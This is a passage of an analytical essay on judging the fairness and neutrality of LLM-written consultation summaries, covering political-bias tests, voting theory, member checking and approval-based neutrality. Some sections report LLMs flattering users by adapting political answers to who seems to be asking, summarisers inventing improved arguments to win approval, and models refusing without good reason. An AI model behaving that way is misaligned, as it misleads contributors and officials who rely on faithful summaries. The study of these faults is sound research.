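Dialect is harder to test, because people who speak different dialects often say different things too. Subbiah and colleagues found that one model's summaries of white men's life stories stayed closer in meaning to the interviews than its summaries of Black people's stories. Another model's were least close for Black men. The researchers suggest that LLMs understand the English of white Americans better. That is plausible, but a symmetry test would need the same story in two dialects.

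Cunningham and colleagues came closer to this by comparing summaries of the original multilingual debates with summaries of the official English translations. Speakers of less widely used languages fared worse in both sets of summaries. The translations may have lost some of what the speakers meant before any LLM summarized them, and the similarity measure may also work less well for those languages.

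*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reworded real complaints from American consumers and asked LLMs to decide what the company should do. Rewording a complaint often changed the monetary decision, but little of this variation followed the writing styles of particular groups. A summariser could likewise drop a point in one wording and keep it in another without disadvantaging any dialect on average. The paper recommends reporting average gaps between groups separately from instability in individual cases. That seems right for consultations too, because a contributor whose point was dropped by chance has reason to object even if every group did equally well.

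Rewriting everything in standard English first does not reliably fix the problem. In the complaints study, it narrowed some gaps between groups, reversed others, and left individual decisions as unstable as before. The tests also have to use imitations of how a group writes, and these imitations are stereotypes, so a model that passes could still be biased on text the group actually wrote.

### Paired prompts

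AI companies use a version of the position swap to test their models for political bias. Anthropic published its method in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair share a topic and task but differ in political side. For example, one might be for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy.

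Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main score is the share of pairs in which both answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Two other scores measure how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused. Refusals need a separate score because a model that refused both requests would be treating the sides equally.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions that the other models had, and Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably change the results. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%, which Anthropic corrected from 28% eleven days after publication.

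Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade its rivals, which could raise suspicions of bias, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two models agreed on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but both models could miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when they disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral and helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

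Anthropic still uses the test. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead uses about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's principle is that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant", which is the symmetry condition in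 words.

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased their answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI puts the bias scores of its GPT-5 models about 30% below those of its earlier models, which were at most 0.138. It also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in ordinary use show any political bias, though this is partly because few people ask slanted political questions.

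Because OpenAI scores each answer separately, a model that treated both sides equally badly would still get a poor result. The method's weakness is that its questions are not true mirror images. On immigration, the charged liberal question is about children dying while seeking asylum, and the charged conservative question is about why the country doesn't use its military to make the border safer. These differ in subject as well as slant, so some of the asymmetry in the results may come from the questions.

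Neither company tested summaries of what other people had said. Someone could adapt the method by giving a model the same hundred statements twice, with the positions swapped the second time, and comparing the space and wording each side gets.

### May's theorem

Social choice theory has names for two of these symmetries. A voting rule is anonymous if it makes no difference who cast which vote, and neutral if swapping the options swaps the result. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. A rule is positively responsive if an option that is tied or ahead wins outright when a voter moves towards it.

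The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the vote totals can matter. If the totals are equal, swapping the options doesn't change them, so the result must also stay the same, and only a tie does. One more vote for either option must then break the tie in its favour, and further votes for that option can't undo its win. If the summary of the assisted dying statements is a single verdict, and group B counts as supporters, these conditions require the verdict to be "in favour".

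May's rule allows ties. A rule that must always name one winner can't be both anonymous and neutral, even with only two people. Suppose Ruth supports the law, Sam opposes it, and the rule's verdict is "support". If they exchange positions, the verdict must become "oppose" by neutrality. But there is still one supporter and one opponent, so by anonymity it must remain "support". Starting from "oppose" leads to the same contradiction. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) notes that this result is so simple that people often treat it as folklore.

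The economist Hervé Moulin found the general condition for n people who each rank m options. An anonymous and neutral rule that always picks one winner exists if and only if m is not a sum of one or more divisors of n greater than 1, with repeats allowed. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof. With 100 people, the divisors include 2 and 5, so no such rule exists for two options or for any number from four upwards (4 is 2 + 2, 7 is 2 + 5, and so on). A rule does exist for three options. With 101 people, a prime number, a rule exists for any number of options up to 100.

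The exception for three options is of limited use because it can require picking everyone's last choice. Suppose 50 people would most like to allow assisted dying, 50 would most like to ban it, each camp ranks the other's choice second, and everyone ranks another consultation last. The only winner that treats the camps alike is another consultation. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) shows that if the rule may never pick an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, the number of people and m! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m, the number of options) must have no common factor above 1. For 100 people and three options, 100 and 6 share the factor 2, so no such rule exists.

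### Tossing a coin or reporting both

One option is to choose between "support" and "oppose" by tossing a coin. Ruth and Sam then have the same chance of being favoured, and swapping their positions doesn't change that, but each individual verdict still favours one of them.

A report doesn't have to name a winner, so it can give both views, as in "One supports the law and one opposes it." But the sentence has to mention one view first, so the summariser still has to choose between them. If one group is larger, the summariser can start with that group and still treat the sides symmetrically. If the groups are equal, any fixed rule for the order favours a side, so the summariser has to toss a coin or print half the copies in each order.

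The same difficulty affects LLMs that judge summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner every time. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position in both orders, and therefore a different summary, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in up to 53%, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. An "equal" option lets judges avoid favoring either summary when a pair is close, but a judge can still answer "equal" in one order and choose a winner in the other.

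### Views with no mirror image

Swapping the sides works best when each statement has an opposite that differs in nothing else, as "I support the bill" does. "In favour, but only if palliative care comes first" has no such opposite. Its apparent reverse, "Against, unless palliative care comes first", says much the same thing. Groups A and C are not exact opposites either, since someone can believe both that people should control their own death and that doctors should never take a life. Rickman had the same problem with plain facts, and excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy because changing the pronouns would have described a different situation.

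Some views also rest on factual claims, and swapping those can make a true statement false. If a contributor writes that Belgium allows assisted dying for children, the reversed statement is false. A summariser who flags only the false version has responded to the facts, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

Deciding which changes should not matter is itself a value judgement. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity. Graders thought that the answers should be the same for 91% of the pairs, and that identity justified a different answer for the rest. Similarly, suppose that in a consultation, one of the ten people in group D mentions being disabled. An official could remove that detail so that the summariser judges only the argument, and any renaming test would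 then be easy to pass. But the contributor may have mentioned it to show that the warning comes from experience.

The test can't settle whether two cases should be treated alike. If bias is a departure from a norm, as Thomas Kelly argues, a difference in treatment is bias only if some norm requires equal treatment, and the tester supplies that norm by choosing what to swap. The tester must also choose how similar the results have to be. Anthropic points out that almost no model would pass if words like "although" had to appear in the same place in both answers, while a test that compared only length would miss loaded wording.

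A summariser can also pass the test by treating every side equally badly. A blank page satisfies the equation for every change. A summariser who invents a foolish argument for each side, or who calls every moral conviction a "concern", also satisfies it. In Xia's voting equivalent, a rule that declares every option a winner, however people vote, is anonymous and neutral. Checking the summary against the statements would catch the invented arguments, and requiring each view to appear would rule out the blank page.

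A view that nobody thought to swap is easier to overlook. If a summariser always leaves out group B's conditional support, exchanging groups A and C will never reveal the omission, because it occurs in both versions. The tester would have to exchange group B with another group, or show the summary to group B's five members.

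## Is a summary fair if the people it summarises approve of it?

Swapping the sides is one way to test a summary. Another is to show it to the people whose views it describes, such as group B's five members, and see whether they approve of it. This approval is called endorsement.

A contributor knows better than anyone whether the summary states their own view correctly. A member of group D, for instance, can say whether "worry" is the right word for their prediction of pressure. But they have no special knowledge of whether the whole summary is fair, because they have not read the other 99 statements. If the summary said that 40 people think taking life is wrong when only 25 do, they could not tell, and members of group C might even be pleased with the mistake.

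The two judgements can also conflict. "Another five are in favour provided palliative care comes first" describes group B accurately, but one of the five could still object to a summary that opens by counting them among 65 supporters. Someone in group A might think the summary cuts their own reason too short and still consider the whole fair. Liking the summary is a separate matter, since people can dislike an accurate account of an argument they are losing.

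### Member checking

Qualitative researchers often return a transcript, an interpretation or a draft of the findings to participants and ask for comments, a practice called member checking. In 1985 Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility" (quoted in Lane and Bourdo, *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*, 2026). Thirty years later Janice Morse advised researchers against it, partly because they have no clear rule for what to do when participants disagree with them.

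Thomas reviewed the published research in 2017 and found little evidence that member checks improve findings. He still thought them useful for getting people's approval for quotations, and where researchers can't guarantee anonymity. The lack of evidence may be partly due to poor reporting. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) says that researchers seldom write more than a sentence about how they did the checks and what came of them.

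Birt and colleagues interviewed 63 people with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, about how they noticed it and when they sought help. To check their findings with these people, they wrote a four-page summary with quotations and space for comments. By then, two of the 63 had died, seven were too ill to receive it, and nurses weren't sure of the addresses of another four. Of the 50 people who were sent a copy, 28 returned it, and nearly all of them agreed with nearly everything in it.

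This is weaker support than it seems, because fewer than half of the original participants replied, and younger people were less likely to reply. The summary also contained statements that were hard to reject, such as that people "sometimes" think a change in their skin is not serious enough for a doctor. One person answered "not in my case", which is compatible with that statement. Birt and colleagues also cite Sue Estroff's warning that patients may accept a researcher's account the way they accept a doctor's decision about treatment.

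Participants may also be unable to judge a summary as a whole. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* points out that they are often poorly prepared to assess findings that combine many people's anonymous answers. It recommends asking clarifying questions during the interview instead. A written consultation has no interview, so a draft summary may be the first chance to ask group B whether "comes first" refers to the whole country or to each patient.

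Lane and Bourdo's own case shows how one-sided an endorsement can be. Lane spent nine months studying a school where a reform had brought Bourdo, the principal, into conflict with some of her teachers. Bourdo read the full case study, corrected minor errors and agreed with the findings, although she found some of the events hard to relive. None of the other participants asked to read it, so she endorsed an account of the conflict that the teachers had not seen in full. Lane and Bourdo also cite Motulsky (2021) on the burden and embarrassment that member checking can cause.

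Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) took findings about a national park in Vietnam back to 88 people, including villagers, park staff and university researchers. Their paper, *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, concludes that the process made the results more trustworthy, but that its greatest value was in dialogue, not "confirming truth". That seems right, particularly because 52 of the 88 had not taken part in the earlier research. Those people could say whether the findings matched life around the park, but not whether the researchers had understood somebody else's interview.

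For a consultation, corrections are probably more useful than approvals. If someone in group B writes back that the summary has dropped their condition, an official can check the complaint against the original statement. An approval such as "Yes, that's fine" might come from someone who checked every word or from someone who wanted to finish quickly. Contributors may also try to change what they said. If the person who wrote "You people should be ashamed" asks for calmer wording, the summariser can accept it as a new statement, but would mislead readers by presenting it as the original.

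### Maximum equal approval

Researchers usually use member checks to find out whether participants think the findings are true. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using approval to define neutrality itself. He starts from a test in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which is whether all the major participants in a dispute can agree that an article presents their views accurately, even if they disagree with one another. Under Stray's definition, which he calls maximum equal approval, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible.

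Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the idea mathematically. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval scores for an answer, each between 0 and 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is then the most even one on the frontier:

```
neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|
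```

Suppose supporters and opponents of assisted dying give five drafts of a summary these average scores:

| Draft | Supporters | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

Draft 4 has the most even scores, but both sides prefer draft 3, so draft 4 is not on the frontier. The other four drafts are on it, and draft 3 wins because the two sides' scores for it differ the least. If drafts didn't have to be on the frontier, a blank page could win by getting zero from everyone.

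If writers can vary the wording in endless small ways, the frontier should be close to a continuous curve, on which one side's score falls as the other's rises. If some answers please one side more and some please the other more, the curve crosses the line s₁ = s₂ exactly once, and any sensible measure of balance selects that point. With only a few drafts, different measures can select different drafts. For example, if one draft scores 0.50 and 0.52 and another scores 0.60 and 0.51, a rule that minimises the difference between the scores selects the first. That draft gives one side 0.10 less than the second draft would, and the other side only 0.01 more. A rule that maximises the lower score selects the second draft, which seems more reasonable. Stray and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference to their results.

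The definition gives each side equal weight, so the 35 opponents count as much as the 65 supporters. This resembles the rule of equal space, applied to approval instead of words, and people who think space should go by headcount can object to it for the same reason. Stray argues in its defence that the people on both sides deserve equal respect, even if their views are not equally good. Stray and colleagues add the practical argument that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. They also allow for a version in which approval is proportional to each side's numbers.

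### PARETO

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and collected 208,152 ratings, published as the PARETO dataset. They chose 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty, and took ten questions about each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five LLMs wrote their usual answer to each question. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side, between an opening and a closing that took no position.

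Participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The main score comes from the statement "I approve of this AI response", where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. Here are some of the averages over all the issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
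| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced format was the most even answer on the frontier for 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's usual answers were just as even on average but, like draft 4, they were rarely on the frontier, because other answers usually scored higher with both sides.

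These results are encouraging, since people who disagree about gun control could easily have disagreed as much about every answer. But a score of 0.60 is an average, not the percentage of people who approved, and it is slightly closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree". Even the balanced format fell a little short of "agree". An average can also hide strong disagreement within a side. If 60 people strongly approve of an answer and 40 strongly disapprove, it scores 0.60, the same as if all 100 had felt mildly positive about it.

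On average, each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower than its approval of answers that argued its own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion (26% among conservatives) and moving money from the police to social services (14% among liberals). Stray and colleagues say the balanced answers were not biased, because they always gave each side a paragraph, and that people objected to seeing the other side at all. Some clearly did, including a participant who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But two paragraphs of equal length can contain arguments of unequal quality, so the format alone does not rule out bias.

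Participants in PARETO were also judging answers to strangers' questions, not summaries of their own words. A person who opposes abortion can tell whether an answer includes a familiar argument against it. In a consultation, members of group C could also tell whether the summary had changed what they wrote. The study shows that a text can be acceptable to people on both sides of an issue, but it is little evidence of whether contributors would recognise themselves in a summary.

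### What people mean by "fair"

The study's participants also rated whether an answer was fair, whether it included their view, whether it was biased against their view and whether it summarised the issue well. These ratings rose and fell together, so they did not separate "my view is stated correctly" from "the whole is fair". Stray and colleagues conclude that they all measure roughly the same thing, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval".

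The fairness ratings are the most worrying, because on average people rated an answer that argued only their own side at least as fair as one that gave both sides. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by at most 2% on average when the other side was included. Stray and colleagues treat this as good news, because including the other side barely lowered the ratings. But it makes group A's judgement that a summary is fair weak evidence that the summary treats group C fairly. Group C's own approval is better evidence, because people gave low approval scores to answers that argued only for the other side. Maximum equal approval has the advantage of requiring approval from both groups.

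In *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), Stray originally planned to ask people a narrower question: whether an answer "includes a fair representation of your view". None of the statements in the later study combines fairness and inclusion in that way. This wording might not have changed the results much, since the other ratings moved together, but it would have been closer to what a contributor knows.

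An earlier study, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), measured representation and fairness separately. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had an LLM interview 500 Americans about what should guide a chatbot's answers to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. The model wrote a short description of each person's values, and participants judged which values were wiser in particular situations. These judgements formed a "moral graph", which links values to those judged wiser. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not chosen their value as the wisest.

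People who feel heard may be more willing to accept a result they would not have chosen. But the two nearly identical percentages could also reflect general goodwill towards a project people had just taken part in. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a deliberately lopsided graph. If 89% of them called that fair too, approval of the real graph would be very weak evidence that it was fair. Officials could test contributors' approval of a consultation summary in the same way.

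### The hostile media effect

People can also reject a text that treats them fairly. In "The Hostile Media Phenomenon" (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians and others in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable.

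At least one group must have been wrong about how the reports treated Israel, although the experiment doesn't show that the reports were perfectly balanced. PARETO has a similar result on a smaller scale. Only 4% of participants' ratings of balanced answers were very low. According to an LLM that sorted the comments, the participant in 45% of these cases complained that the answer was one-sided or unbalanced, even though all these answers had a paragraph for each side.

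A consultation summary may be fair even if many contributors reject it. Stray allows for this by looking for the highest approval that both sides can reach, rather than setting a fixed pass mark. Stray suggests that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

The effect is a bigger problem if one side is more suspicious than the other. Suppose opponents of assisted dying distrust LLMs and score every machine-written summary 0.10 lower than they would score the same text from a person. Draft 3 would then score 0.66 and 0.55. To make the scores equal again, the summariser would have to move the text towards the opponents only because they distrust LLMs. In PARETO, both sides gave the balanced answers almost the same average score, so this does not seem to have been a large problem there. It could be one in a consultation where one side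 distrusts the government.

### Agreement about slant

Asking people which side a text favours can give better evidence of its fairness than asking whether they like it. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers by 24 LLMs to questions on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers' partisan slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that people saw a left-wing lean in nearly every model's answers on 18 of the 30 questions.

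The hostile media effect can't easily explain this, because it would lead Democrats to see bias against themselves. When people say a text favours their own side, they are less likely to be complaining for partisan reasons. So if members of group A said a summary was too kind to supporters of assisted dying, an official should probably take that more seriously than the same complaint from group C.

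However, an answer can be bad even if readers perceive no slant in it, as a refusal would be. In the slant study, instructing the models to be neutral made their answers more ambivalent and reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans. That may improve an answer to a policy question, but an ambivalent summary could misrepresent the 25 people in group C, who have no doubt that taking life is wrong.

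### Refusing on purpose

Participants in PARETO had little reason to lie because their ratings decided nothing, but contributors to a consultation would have a reason if their ratings determined which summary a minister read. Suppose the opponents in the example give zero to every draft except draft 5, their favourite. Draft 1 now beats drafts 2, 3 and 4, since the opponents rate all four equally and the supporters like draft 1 best. Only drafts 1 and 5 remain on the frontier, and draft 5 wins because its difference is smaller, at 0.33 against 0.80.

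The supporters could respond by giving zero to everything except draft 1. Draft 3, which both sides honestly rated at about 0.65, would then get zero from everyone, leaving a choice between the two most one-sided drafts.

Organisers can make this harder by showing each contributor only one draft, as PARETO did, so nobody knows the alternatives. A determined opponent can still give a low score to any draft that seems to favour the other side too much. It may work better to ask contributors to mark the sentence they object to and explain what is wrong with it. An official can check a complaint such as "This says 40, but only 25 people said it", but a score of zero doesn't show what the contributor objected to.

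### Writing for approval

A summariser can also win approval by flattery. LLMs adapt their political answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment with six models and 30,990 responses. All six leaned left on three standard tests, but their answers shifted a lot when they were told the person asking was a conservative Republican. An LLM that knows which group a contributor belongs to could therefore write a slightly different summary for each group and get high scores from all of them.

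Requiring everyone to rate the same text prevents that, but a single text can flatter several groups at once. If the summariser replaces group C's angry statement with the argument about equal protection, group C's members may be delighted with the improvement. If the same happened with every other group, the summary would get high approval even though nobody had said what it reports. This risk would grow if developers followed Stray's suggestion to train a model to predict each side's approval and use the predictions to guide the writing.

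Stray and colleagues expect approval to make answers more accurate, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave this for future studies to test. Their expectation is plausible for public arguments that both sides know well, but approval doesn't protect against invented improvements to a group's case. Group A can't know whether anyone in group C made the argument about equal protection, so somebody still has to compare the summary with the statements.

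### Absent people and undefined sides

Only people who are asked and reply can approve of a summary. In the melanoma study, patients who had died or become too ill could not say whether the findings matched their experience. A consultation on assisted dying would face the same problem with some of the people whose statements matter most. Officials could ask relatives or patients' organisations instead, but their approval would show only that the summary seemed right to them. A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people didn't reply.

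Someone also has to decide which sides need to approve. Stray and colleagues divided people on each issue by their answer to a survey question. For gun control, they considered several questions from past polls and chose one about whether the government should impose stricter measures or protect broad gun rights. A person who wants both has to choose one, and then counts the same as everyone else on that side in the approval score.

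They suggest future versions could find the sides in the data using justified representation, which guarantees a place to any large enough group with a shared view. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the most a test can handle in practice. With five, a group would need 20 of the hundred contributors to be guaranteed its own side, so neither group B nor group D would be large enough.

Equal approval also treats the sides as equals when one may have much more power. Critics of such formal equality, including the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, argue that it preserves existing injustice. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities are often the less powerful side, so giving a small side as much weight as a large one helps them. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. The reply about minorities works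 only if the minority counts as a side, and the ten people in group D would instead be part of the opposition, where group C outnumbers them.

How organisers divide people into sides can even decide whether a summary passes. Suppose group A gives a summary an average of 0.70, groups C and D give it 0.65, and group B gives it zero because it leaves out palliative care. If group B counts as supporters, the supporters' average is about 0.65, the same as the opponents', and the summary looks almost neutral. If organisers instead divide people by whether they would accept the law with no conditions, group B joins the other side. The averages become 0.70 for group A and 0.57 for everyone else, so the summary seems to favour group A even though nobody has changed a rating. Publishing the scores for each of the four groups would at least show readers that group B rejected the summary completely.

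## Can one summary be more neutral than another?

A summary that only group B rejects seems fairer than one that all four groups reject, even if neither is neutral. This comparison is easy because the first summary does at least as well with every group. Most comparisons are harder and depend on what is supposed to be neutral.

### Procedure, aim and effect

Philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality as a duty of the state, which many liberals think should not favour one idea of a good life over others. John Rawls distinguished three kinds. As Rudisill explains in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, a procedure is neutral if its justification appeals to no values, or only to values shared by everyone it affects. A policy is neutral in aim if the reasons for it do not include promoting a particular idea of a good life. It is neutral in effect if it does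 not help some of these ideas spread more than others. Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ideas people adopt, according to Dai and Xiao's *Embracing Contradiction* (2025).

The summary that begins "Contributors favour assisted dying by almost two to one" may be neutral in aim, if its writer only wanted to report the numbers. It probably isn't neutral in effect, since a minister who thinks the question is nearly settled is more likely to back the bill. But the bare figures of 65 and 35 could have the same effect, so strictly requiring neutral effects might rule out reporting the count at all.

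Aims are hard to check, and it is unclear what would count as an LLM's aim. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* adds a further kind, neutrality of treatment, which means helping or hindering rival views equally. Suppose a government gives the majority religion official status only to strengthen its own authority. It has not judged whether the religion is true or valuable, so its intentions count as neutral, but it has favoured one religion. Similarly, a summariser who quotes only supporters because their statements are shorter has treated the sides unequally without meaning to. Readers can look for unequal treatment in the text, so neutrality of treatment is the most useful of these kinds for comparing two summaries.

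### How far from what?

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) takes this remark as its starting point. But according to *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), Raz also argued that a state can't even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life.

The two claims are compatible if degrees of neutrality need a baseline. Raz's example is Uruguay, which had no links with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that only one of them lacked. By ordinary standards, it stayed neutral if it sent nothing. But if failing to help counts as hindering, sending nothing hindered the country with the shortage. Raz thought there are always conflicting baselines like these and no rational grounds for preferring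 one. Once somebody picks a baseline, we can say how far Uruguay departed from it.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline is what the warring countries could reasonably expect from others. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations also vary. Sadurski's idea may work better for consultations than for wars, because organisers can set the expectations themselves. If they tell contributors in advance that the summary will mention every distinct reason, anyone whose reason is left out has a clear complaint.

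Even with an agreed baseline, it can be unclear which of two options is closer to neutral. Iwasa gives an example in which one person wants −4 units of something the state provides and another wants 6. Providing 1 unit is equally far from both wishes. If a third person wants exactly 1, that amount favours them, and no other amount is equally far from all three wishes. Iwasa says the state could still approximate neutrality by providing an amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000.

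Whether one summary is more neutral than another depends on how we compare people's distances from it. When the state provides 1 unit, the three people are 5, 5 and 0 units from what they want. When it provides 1,000, they are 1,004, 994 and 999 units away. The largest difference between two people rises from 5 units to 10, but as a share of the larger distance it falls from 100% to about 1%. The summary "People hold a range of views on assisted dying" is like the 1,000-unit case, since it is about equally far from what everyone said, and the minister learns almost nothing from it.

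### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why political neutrality is impossible in theory. The ideal itself favours values such as tolerance. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully know a decision's consequences or the intentions behind it. They add that AI models learn bias from their training data and from the people who rate their answers, and that a model with no bias on average could still give a biased answer.

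These reasons are weaker against a report than against an answer that offers an opinion, because a report that attributes each view to its holders doesn't have to take a middle position. Researchers have not solved the problem with training, but that doesn't mean it can't be solved. Fisher and colleagues also accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who agree to base them on values such as tolerance.

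They propose eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality. They designed these for AI systems in general, and some suit summaries better than others:

| Technique | What it involves | Use in a consultation summary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | None, since the minister gets no summary |
| Avoidance | Giving related information instead of an answer | Little, as in "The committee received 100 statements" |
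| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | The normal form of a report |
| Output transparency | Labelling an answer's bias | A note on how the summary leans |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating users and topics alike | The same rules for both sides and every reader |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own bias | Harmful, since each reader would see what they already think |
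| System transparency | Publishing a system's known biases | Published test results for the model |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Summaries from several summarisers |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Uniform neutrality does best and fails only on control, because it ignores what individual users want. Reasonable pluralism fails on safety and clarity. A long list of views can overload readers, and it can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable.

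The researchers then tested which techniques models used in single answers to political questions. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 69% of its answers about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer.

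GPT-4o also labelled the answers, which may have helped its own results. Human checkers agreed with its labels 75% of the time in a small sample. The researchers chose the desired technique for each type of question themselves and called these choices subjective. The models are now old. More importantly for summaries, a label of "reasonable pluralism" means that an answer gave several views, but doesn't show whether it gave them accurately or in suitable proportions.

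### A partial ranking

People judge whether a summary is biased by several standards, including proportional space and equal space. If one summary does at least as well as another on every standard people use, and better on at least one, we can call it more neutral without deciding which standard matters most.

The table compares five ways of dividing 100 words among the four groups. The last two columns give the number of words that would have to move from one group to another to make the space proportional or equal, so lower numbers are better.

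| Draft | Words for A, B, C, D | Distance from proportional | Distance from equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 5, 25, 10 | 0 | 35 |
| 2 | 40, 15, 25, 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 35 | 0 |
| 4 | 60, 0, 40, 0 | 15 | 50 |
| 5 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 75 |

Draft 5 is worse than every other draft on both standards, so it is the least neutral. Draft 4, which leaves out groups B and D, is worse than draft 1 on both. But only five of the ten possible comparisons can be settled this way. Drafts 1, 2 and 3 can't be ranked against one another. Drafts 3 and 4 can't be ranked either, because draft 4 is closer to proportional space even though it omits two groups.

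To rank the rest, someone has to decide how much each standard counts. If distance in words from each standard counts equally, drafts 1, 2 and 3 tie with a total of 35. If distance from proportional space counts double, draft 1 is best with 35, ahead of draft 2 with 55 and draft 3 with 70. If distance from equal space counts double, draft 3 is best.

People can rank some of the drafts without agreeing on exact weights. Draft 4 is more neutral than draft 3 only if proportional space counts more than two and a half times as much as equal space, and more neutral than draft 2 only if proportional space counts more than seven times as much. People who accept that proportional space counts at most twice as much can therefore agree that draft 4 is less neutral than the first three, even if they never agree on how to rank those three.

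Dai and Xiao are more hopeful about conflicting standards. They treat neutrality as having several measures that no system can fully satisfy at once, and compare it with fairness in automated decisions, where mathematicians have proved a similar conflict. They cite a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying conflicting fairness measures when the researchers did not require them to be met exactly.

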